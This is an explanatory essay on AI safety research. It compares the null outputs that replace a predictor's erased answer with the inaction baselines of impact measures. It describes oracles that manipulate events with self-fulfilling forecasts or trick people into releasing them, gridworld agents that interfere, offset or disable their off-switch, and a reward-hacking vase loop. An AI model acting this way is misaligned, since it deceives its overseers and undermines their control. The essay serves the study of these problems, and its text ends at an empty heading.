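# Inaction baselines from impact measures as a guide to replacing a predictor's removed answer

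## Why a predictor's answer is removed, and why something must replace it

A predictor, also known as an oracle, is an AI system that only answers questions, mostly by giving probabilities of events. AI safety researchers have studied predictors as an alternative to AI agents because a predictor can affect the world only through its answers. But people act on those answers, and their actions can change the events they asked about. One proposed remedy is the counterfactual query, a question about what would happen if nobody received the predictor's answer, or if the answer had no effect. Something must then replace the removed answer, such as a blank, a refusal or a fixed default. This replacement is the null output, and different null outputs can lead to different estimates.

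A similar problem came up in research on AI side effects. An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world in ways its task did not call for, by comparing the actual world with a reference world called the baseline. The baseline might be a world in which the agent never acts, or one in which it skips only its current action. The literature seldom connects baselines with null outputs, so applying lessons from one to the other is largely inference, which requires an exact account of the predictor's problem.

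### A forecast that changes its own truth

A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it describes, because people act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a recommended driving route that is no longer the fastest because so many drivers follow the advice and clog the road. The problem is much older than machine learning. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) connects it with a long debate over whether anyone can predict social events at all, to which Morgenstern, Merton and Popper contributed between 1928 and 1957. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, used a fixed-point theorem to show that a public prediction can stay correct after it is announced if the public's reaction varies continuously with the prediction.

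There may be several such predictions for one event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints the probability p, the probability of a run becomes

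f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these three forecasts is accurate once the newspaper prints it. Other forecasts are inaccurate. For example, if the newspaper prints 30%, the real chance is 24.6%, and if it prints 75%, the real chance is 77.2%.

For some questions, every announced answer is wrong. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Cases are few with distancing and many without it, so high and low forecasts are both wrong. The 1954 result does not apply because the public reaction jumps at one half.

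Suppose now that the newspaper's developers score the predictor on outcomes, with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays a forecaster most, on average, for reporting its true probability, on condition that the report does not influence the event. The quadratic rule is a common one. It pays twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Combining it with the bank-run formula gives these expected scores:

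| Printed chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.623 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 0.647 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% score exactly the same, although the bank will probably survive under the first and probably fail under the second. Both score far higher than 60%, because the quadratic rule gives an accurate forecast a higher score the closer it is to certainty. The highest-scoring forecast, 100%, is inaccurate. If the newspaper prints it, the chance of a run rises to 94.6%, and the gain from a nearly certain outcome outweighs the penalty for being about five points off. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about, leaving aside forecasts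 that rule out some outcome entirely. In 948 simulated random cases with five possible outcomes each, they found an average distance of 0.100 between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution.

A predictor that maximises such a score can therefore raise it by steering events toward its prediction. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) give the example of a trusted system that predicts a share price of zero within a week. The prediction may bankrupt the company, and the system then receives full reward for accuracy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the worry to whole futures. Highly predictable worlds score well but need not be good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Heitzig objects to the system choosing between several answers that would each come true. Any rule it uses to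 pick one is a form of discretion, and a capable system could learn to bend that rule toward outcomes it favours.

None of this shows that a trained predictor would behave this way. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out, a model trained on historical data has no examples of its own predictions influencing that data, so training doesn't reward it for taking that influence into account. Training doesn't penalise it for doing so either, so its behaviour once people act on its answers depends on how it generalises, which nobody can determine from the training data.

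A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the event. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than the same errors at others. They also prove that no rule can achieve this accuracy for events with three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the predictor still has an incentive to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, because either the highest or the lowest of them scores best, which in the bank example means 90% or 10%.

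### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, kept the scoring rule and changed when it applies. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it from confinement, which would earn it the maximum reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes the incentive to give that answer, but it also removes any incentive to give a useful one. Their design, the counterfactual oracle, restores the incentive to give a useful answer without restoring the incentive to manipulate people.

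It works as follows. People ask the oracle for the value of some quantity F, say a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer o. A random device then decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs, and the probability of E is small. In the usual case there is no erasure. The operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. In the rare case of an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system records the answer, waits until the real value of F is known, takes that value from a source fixed in advance, and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S. The reward is

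R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it does not.

The multiplier I_E means that only the erased case can earn anything. In that case the answer reaches no reader, so it cannot affect F, and the expected value of F given E is the same for every answer the oracle might give:

𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E].

With the scoring rule S = −(F − o)², the expected reward works out as

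𝔼[R] = −P(E) × (Var[F | E] + (𝔼[F | E] − o)²).

The oracle controls only the last term, and it does best by setting o equal to 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody sees the answer. Erasure also makes the variance term a constant. When people listen to an ordinary oracle, the variance of F depends on the answer, so the oracle can score better by giving an answer that makes F more predictable. The small probability P(E) scales down the whole reward but doesn't change which answer is best, so erasures can be rare and most answers can still reach their readers.

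Everitt and colleagues present the same argument as a causal diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual world, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react to it. The reward depends on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer, and no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward. The answer can therefore still influence the actual world, but the predictor gains no reward from that influence.

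Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When the public saw the prediction, the company made 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 after an erasure made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the public saw a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the episodes where the public saw the prediction.

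This remaining error is a drawback of the method. For the same company, the self-fulfilling announcement would have been 10.5, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's answer of 6 correctly describes what would happen without an announcement, but its readers live in a world where one was made. The difference hardly matters when answers have little effect on events, but here publishing an answer changes the outcome a lot.

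The argument also rests on three conditions that the formula leaves out. First, the automatic scoring system must be secure against manipulation. Second, the question must have an answer that somebody will measure after an erasure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must commit to testing it even if they never see the prediction. Third, the episodes must be separate, with each question carrying its own reward and the oracle having no stake in later ones. Suppose the oracle instead maximised its total reward over a year of questions. An answer that people read in March would earn no reward then, but it could make the world more predictable in June, when an erasure might bring one. The equation above would still hold for each question taken alone, but maximising the total would restore the incentive to manipulate.

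A predictor treats episodes as separate only if it is motivated to, and it is uncertain whether training produces that motivation. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the design as ordinary machine learning in which chance decides which episodes the model learns from. The model is meant to pursue low error on the current episode, given that the episode is selected for training, but the paper lists among its open problems that training may yield a model with a different goal. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that many training procedures produce predictors concerned only with the current episode by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely. They add that learning only from hidden answers is slow and expensive.

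### From a real erasure to a supposed one

The counterfactual oracle needs a reward, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a plain sequence predictor could do the same job. Armstrong replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) with a version that has no reward function. The predictor receives a history of past observations and its own past predictions, and has to predict the next observation. Sometimes the operators erase the prediction, and a special message, e, enters the history just before it. The predictor must always give the best prediction for the history with e at the end, whether or not an erasure will happen. If no information leaks out, the probability of the next observation after e is the same whatever the prediction is.

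Armstrong finds the result easier to interpret than an ordinary sequence predictor's output, because it is what people would have observed had they not seen the prediction, and its definition is not circular. Running the predictor twice, with and without e, also gives a rough measure of how much influence the prediction could have. A predictor with a causal model of the world can condition on the erasure directly, without the explicit message.

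*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further in turning the erasure from an event into an assumption. The erasure happens only inside the system's planning model, where people always face a blank screen, while in the real world they see every answer. This avoids hiding answers from people who need them, but it leaves the system with no records of a blank screen to learn from. The suggested workaround is to use occasions when people received an answer to some other question that told them nothing about the present one. That may be a fair substitute, though people who were reading about something else are not quite in the position of people who asked a question and received nothing.

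A supposition also has to be plausible under the predictor's model of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that people rarely ignore powerful predictive models, so a model told to suppose that they did may infer that something very odd has happened, for instance that a deceptive AI has already taken control. The proposed solution again uses a random device. People commit in advance to ignoring the output if a truly random number generator produces a certain number, and the query supposes that it did. This gives the ignored answer an ordinary explanation, as long as the model also assumes that nobody tampered with the generator.

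Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, adopt the counterfactual query for their Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They want the system to have exactly one correct probability for each query, because a choice among equally correct answers could give a hidden agent an opportunity to act. Self-fulfilling forecasts create such a choice, so they let users ask for the probability of a future event on the assumption that the system's output has no influence on reality, for example because the output is "immediately deleted" or because "a predefined mitigating action is taken". The assumed situation need not match the real one, but it must be consistent with what the system has learned, because a conditional probability is undefined if the condition is impossible.

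The two examples in the parenthesis, deleting the answer and taking a predefined mitigating action, are different null outputs. In the bank example, if somebody deletes the forecast, depositors open the newspaper, find no figure, and act on whatever else they know. Suppose instead that the predefined action is a government guarantee of all deposits (an invented case, as Bengio and colleagues do not specify an action). The guarantee could prevent a run that would have happened under deletion. The predictor might then correctly report a very low probability of a run in the world with the guarantee, and depositors who have no guarantee would take it as news about their own world. The estimate includes the effects of the new cause that a mitigating action adds, while deletion only removes a cause. Elsewhere in the same work, Bengio and colleagues mention a further possibility, a simulated world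 in which the Scientist AI does not exist. Depositors in that world would never have come to expect a forecast.

### Three choices in every null output

When an erasure really happens, many of these details are already fixed. The random device hides the answer, the world continues from where it was, including whatever people had already read, and the scoring system records what follows. A supposed erasure leaves no such record, so somebody has to specify what the supposed world contains. Otherwise the predictor fills it in, which gives it back some of the freedom the query was meant to remove. Three things need to be decided, and existing proposals either handle them differently or don't address them.

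One question is whether the predictor's earlier answers are removed too. In Armstrong's sequence version, they stay in the history and only the current prediction is missing. A world in which the predictor never existed contains none of them. Bengio and colleagues mention only the AI's output, which fits either reading. They require the system to start each query with no memory of previous ones, but this doesn't settle the question, because the depositors still remember what the newspaper printed last week. The choice resembles the one between an agent that has never acted and an agent that skips a single action.

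We also have to decide how to treat later answers. Suppose the newspaper withholds Monday's forecast but prints a new one on Tuesday, while the bank is still open. Monday's estimate then has to take Tuesday's forecast into account, and a self-fulfilling answer may return through that forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a version of this problem and forbade operators from asking a second oracle an erased question. A query that mentions only the present answer includes no such rule.

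Designs differ in what they show readers in place of the removed answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* specifies a blank screen. Rubi and Johannes consider replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives out a fixed set of probabilities. A later design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), has an explicit symbol for "no prediction". This choice can change the outcome. In the bank-run formula, the chance of a run is 47.6% if the newspaper prints a standing 50% whenever it withholds a forecast, but 10% if it prints a standing 10%. The formula gives no value for an empty space, so somebody would have to find out how depositors react to one.

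## Three baselines for measuring an agent's impact

Researchers who design impact measures also have to describe a world with something missing, but they remove an agent's actions instead of a predictor's answer. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone on the way. If a vase stands on the shortest path and the reward depends only on speed, the robot will walk into it. An impact measure discourages such damage without a list, but its designers have to choose a baseline, and they have mainly considered three.

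### The penalty and the reference worlds

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The state s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent will do damage that its task requires but not damage that only saves time. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Walking into the vase saves only a few steps, so the penalty outweighs the gain. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds that this form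 covers most proposals in the literature.

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and takes three actions, a₀, a₁ and a₂, which bring the world to state s₃. Write s₃⁽ᵏ⁾ for the state the world would be in at step 3 if the agent took its first k actions as before and then did nothing. The baselines compare s₃ with these states:

| Baseline | What the agent does in the reference world | State compared with s₃ |
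|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Has not begun, and no time has passed | s₀ |
| Inaction | Nothing, nothing, nothing | s₃⁽⁰⁾ |
| Stepwise inaction | a₀, a₁, nothing | s₃⁽²⁾ |

After t steps the three states are s₀, sₜ⁽⁰⁾ and sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. The starting state is in the past, while both inaction baselines are counterfactual states at step t. If the environment changes only when the agent changes it, the inaction baseline sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the same as the starting state.

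"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the actual world with one where nobody ever switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that is present but always chooses an action with no effect. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines can differ, because an agent may influence its surroundings just by being there. In much the same way, deleting a predictor's answer differs from supposing that the predictor never existed.

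The choice of deviation measure, d, is separate from the choice of baseline. One simple measure is how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability solves this by measuring how much less reachable each possible state is from the actual state than from the baseline, then averaging over all states. In a world with two vases and four states, breaking one vase puts two states out of reach and gives a penalty of 1/2, while breaking both puts three out of reach and gives 3/4. Discounted versions also count a state as less reachable if it takes longer to reach.

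*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility, which uses a set of additional reward functions in place of states. It adds up how much an action changes the best score the agent could still achieve on each function. Gains count as well as losses because the agent's designers want to discourage it from gaining options by avoiding being switched off.

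### Interference under the starting-state baseline

Many environments change on their own. The hands of a clock move, and people go about their business. The starting-state baseline counts all of these changes as the agent's impact, so the agent can lower its penalty by preventing changes it did not cause, a behavior called interference.

The standard example is a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and the penalty rises as if the agent had destroyed it. So the agent pushes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. Under the inaction baseline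 the agent has no reason to do this, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the example into a formal definition. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the part of the reward that concerns its impact. Let W(π) be the total of that part, discounted over time, for an agent that follows policy π from the start, and let π′ be a default policy such as doing nothing. An incentive to interfere exists if, for some policy π,

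W(π) > W(π′).

In other words, an agent without a task should have nothing better to do than follow the default.

The simplest example is a world with two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first state to the second and can never return, but the agent can keep it in the first. The agent earns a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each of which requires reaching one of the two states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns more by keeping the world in the first state unless future tasks are at least a hundred times as likely to require the second state as the first.

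Their fix was to give the bonus only for future tasks that the agent could also have achieved if it had followed the default policy from the beginning. They proved that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the fix reduced interference from every episode to none when the bonus was calculated exactly. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the fix reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

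Chance complicates the comparison. Suppose a person who enters the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person knock it over on those occasions and leave the vase alone on the others. Comparing averages isn't enough to ensure this, because an agent that always stopped the person and then broke the vase itself 10% of the time would match the average. Krakovna and her co-authors therefore want to compare the agent's behaviour with what would have happened on that particular occasion, given the same random events. They can replay random events in a simulator, but don't know how to do the same in the real world.

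Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline. In a chaotic environment, almost any action greatly changes the particular course of events, so an agent that compares single courses of events will find that every action has a huge impact and may do nothing. As of 2021, they knew of no impact measure that compared probabilities in this way.

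### Offsetting under the inaction baseline

The inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive. In another simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Once it has collected its reward, the agent avoids further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, a behavior called offsetting.

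An intact vase counts as a deviation because of discounting, even though the agent could still break it. Breaking a vase that stands safely beside the belt takes a few steps, so the states with a broken vase are slightly less reachable than they would be if it had already broken. A measure that penalises only irreversible losses gives no penalty for the rescue, so the agent has nothing to offset.

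Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to rewards that cover a task but not its consequences. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, which here is the removal of the vase from the belt. The purpose of removing the vase was to keep it whole, but the reward function doesn't include that outcome, so nothing balances the penalty on it. Except in simple tasks, designers can't reward every good consequence.

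Krakovna has pointed out a further limitation of the inaction baseline. It protects what others would have done anyway, such as eating the dish in the sushi restaurant, but it interferes with their reactions to what the agent does. Suppose the agent delivers a box of paint and somebody then decides to paint a wall. If the agent had never acted, there would have been no paint for the wall, so the painting counts as the agent's impact, and the agent has a reason to stop it.

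Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, by contrast, the agent gains nothing by stopping the painter once the paint has arrived, because the painting is already part of what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on. If the penalty includes the later effects of delivering the paint, people's reactions can still count when the agent decides whether to deliver it. The agent will then prefer actions that people respond to less, which is often desirable but could also lead it to restrict people's responses in advance.

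Turner and colleagues describe these differences as assumptions about how the world came to suit human purposes. Choosing the starting state as the baseline means assuming that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. Choosing the inaction baseline means assuming that the processes already under way would have kept it in good order. Choosing the stepwise-inaction baseline means assuming that such processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

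### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. An agent that rescues a vase is penalized once, in the step when it earns the reward. From then on, the baseline includes the intact vase, so breaking it would count as a new impact.

But updating the baseline at every step can let damage go unpenalised. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still whole and falling. When it hits the ground, the baseline is the world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. The vase breaks in that world too, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

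The usual fix is to compare two inaction rollouts, simulated continuations in which the agent does nothing from some step on. One starts from the actual state just after the agent lets go of the vase, and the vase falls and breaks. The other starts from the baseline state, in which the agent is still holding the vase, and the vase stays whole. The comparison reveals the damage while the vase is still falling, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go.

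An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much rollouts can change the penalty. An agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only additional reward function gives one point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once allows a total of 250 points, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it still allows 249. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore only 1 without rollouts. Rollouts compare an agent that stays on with one that is off for good, which raises the penalty to about 250.

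Designers still have to choose how far to look ahead. Turner and colleagues compare the two continuations at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted sum over all later steps, where the step k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ and γ is the discount factor. Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. If an agent jumps, for example, it can't prepare to land in such a rollout, so the penalty reflects a fall that it would have avoided. They prefer to simulate what the agent plans to do next. They also note that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for the driver of a moving car.

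### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these arguments in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares, in which an agent learns by trial and error. They combined all three baselines with several deviation measures. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one where a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it.

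Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour with a function that the agent never saw, on a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. They also tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best for each combination. A failure therefore means that none of these weights produced good behaviour. The discounted form of relative reachability gave these results:

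| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interferes | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Some of these results changed with other deviation measures. The simple measure based on returning to the baseline state failed the box test under every baseline, because the agent can't restore the original arrangement whichever route it takes, so it receives the maximum penalty for both. Relative reachability without discounting passed the vase test even under the inaction baseline, as long as it counted only losses, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible.

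An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, but 0 in the box world. In the first two, the danger came mostly from the penalty, because a badly chosen baseline made an agent do worse than one with no penalty.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests with attainable utility, using 30 randomly generated reward functions as the additional ones. The agents received no description of what counted as a side effect. In the main comparison they planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, and the versions differed only in the baseline or another single design choice:

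| Behaviour to avoid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Only the stepwise-inaction baseline passed every test, and only with rollouts and a penalty on gains as well as losses. A model-free version, which could not compute rollouts, disabled the off-switch. So did a version that penalised only losses, since an agent that stays on loses no options. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later applied attainable utility to larger environments and found that one randomly generated reward function was enough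 for an agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. That result is more about how to measure deviation than which baseline to choose.

The two sets of gridworld tests agree, but they are weak evidence about how often these incentives would cause problems elsewhere. The researchers built the worlds to bring out particular failures, and small details affected the results. For example, the simple measure based on returning to the baseline state passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, even though that combination should have made the agent interfere. It passed because no action could restore the starting arrangement, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

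In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a similar problem with the vase world. In her first version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She prevented this by arranging the belt so the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She had come to think the reward in this test was badly designed, because it was given for rescuing the vase when the goal was an unbroken vase.

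### When offsetting is desirable

By 2020 Krakovna had also changed her mind about the stepwise-inaction baseline. She explains why in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), where she argues that the feature that prevents offsetting also weakens the penalty on delayed effects. Inaction rollouts only partly fix this.

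In her main example, an agent must open the door to leave the house and go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. When it opens the door, the vase breaks in the inaction rollout, and the agent is penalized for that. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door, because in the rollout it does nothing more. One step later, the door is already open, so a broken vase has become the default outcome. Leaving the door open now adds no penalty. Closing it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty and may even add a second one for departing from the default.

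To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 10, that nothing else counts, and that the weight β is 1. The total penalties are then:

| What the agent does | Stepwise inaction, only losses count | Stepwise inaction, any change counts | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 10 | 10 | 10 at every step after the vase breaks |
| Closes the door | 10 | 20 | 0 |

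The inaction baseline gives the right incentive because in its reference world the agent never left the house and the vase is whole. Closing the door brings the actual world back to that condition, and is also a clear case of offsetting because the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action.

In a second example, with higher stakes, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and by default it then keeps rolling, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The stepwise-inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the collision when the car accelerates and gives it no reason to brake afterwards. In a reply to the post, Armstrong wrote that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. Before the car accelerates, a collision counts as serious damage, but once the car is moving, the collision is what will happen if the agent does nothing.

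Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on how the effect relates to the task. The agent opened the door only to reach the store, and nobody wanted the open door's other consequences. The unbroken vase beside the conveyor belt was the purpose of the task. The agent's own actions caused both effects, and no baseline alone can distinguish them. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both, while the stepwise-inaction baseline encourages it to undo neither.

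Krakovna's solution was to return to the inaction baseline and let the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it loses future rewards by breaking the vase. If designers can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. The new baseline then starts from the world after the rescue, while the effects of intermediate steps such as opening a door still count.

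Lindner and colleagues have three objections to relying on the task reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to do so may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the rewarded states despite their side effects. Many tasks have no final state that shows they are complete. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that a new baseline is needed. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the environment and forbidding the agent from undoing anything that follows causally from the goal, while allowing it to undo everything else. This would protect the rescued vase and still let the agent close the door, but it requires a causal graph and a clearly defined goal.

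The problem is worse for more ambitious tasks. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked about an AI that invents a cure for cancer. The people it saves will live longer and do many things they otherwise would not have, and a reward function would have to cover all of these consequences to stop the agent from offsetting them. Krakovna agreed that this would be difficult and said she had no good answer.

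Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that closing a door a moment after opening it is usually harmless, but reversing a change made long ago can do serious harm because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could then undo its recent effects but would have no incentive to undo old ones. The penalty would still miss effects that appear only after the period ends.

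### The baselines in recent work

Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2021. Newer papers still use inaction as a reference, but few seem to test one baseline against another.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adopts the stepwise-inaction baseline because of the earlier arguments for it. Its gridworlds draw on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a valuable vat to save a child who has fallen in. The researchers varied the agent's rewards but kept the baseline the same. In one world with a trapped person, an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat happened to be in its way. Adding a penalty for side effects reduced this to 0.3%, and also rewarding the agent for helping others raised it to 99.8%. If the agent does nothing, the vat stays whole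 and the person stays trapped, so a penalty for departing from that outcome discourages a rescue.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty for supervising AI agents. Its method compares each proposed action with a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an agent's performance detrimental if it leads to a world that is worse, by human preferences, than the world without the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase meets this condition, so they add a second, much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. How catastrophic an outcome is depends on how far its value falls from that of the world without the agent towards this lower point. An impact measure could penalise a cure for cancer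 because it is a large departure from the world without the agent. Marklund and colleagues would count the cure as a benefit, but only because their definition includes what people value, which designers of impact measures had hoped to avoid specifying.

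## Do interference and offsetting arise for a predictor?

An agent interferes or offsets because its impact measure makes this worthwhile. A predictor would develop the same faults only if a null output affected it the way a baseline affects an agent. This comparison assumes that impact measures and counterfactual queries both need a reference world without the system's influence, that both construct that world by removing something the system put out, and that a badly chosen reference world does the same kind of harm in both cases. Early work on the two problems supports the first two assumptions. The third is weaker, because a baseline is part of what an agent maximises, while a null output is part of the question a predictor answers.

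### The AI that was never switched on

Stuart Armstrong worked on both problems and used much the same device for each. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI to filter spam or make paperclips without otherwise changing the world. They gave it the objective

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ is the weight of the penalty. To calculate R, the AI has to compare the actual world with one where nobody ever succeeded in switching it on. But if its designers are certain to switch it on, that other world has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

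Their solution was to leave the start to chance. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the arrival of the signal X and its failure ¬X. One version of the penalty describes each possible world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

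R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

This is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of measurements.

The erasure event plays a similar role for the counterfactual oracle. Like the blocked signal, it is an accident with an ordinary cause, and it can be very rare because the calculation uses only probabilities conditional on it. But the blocked signal removes the AI and everything it would ever have done, as the inaction baseline does, while an erasure removes a single answer from an AI that has already run. Also, the signal never has to fail, because the AI calculates R from its own probabilities, whereas the oracle needs real erasures to earn any reward. A counterfactual query that only supposes an erasure is closer to the low-impact design in this respect.

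The low-impact design also had some of the same problems. If the signal failed, people would probably doubt that the failure was an accident and try again, much as they might repeat a question after an erasure. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested sealing the AI in a box so that nobody could see whether it was running. Any difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions, not its presence.

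Armstrong and Levinstein also needed something to replace a missing output. An AI that sends people a message reveals that it is on, so the message counts as impact. To allow the message while still penalising other effects, they compared worlds with the AI on and off, given the same message in both. This requires some chance of that message appearing when the AI is off, so they added a second system that sends random messages. They also considered using a human, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. These are effectively null outputs, although their purpose was to make a penalty calculable, not to obtain a forecast.

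### Bad incentives and wrong answers

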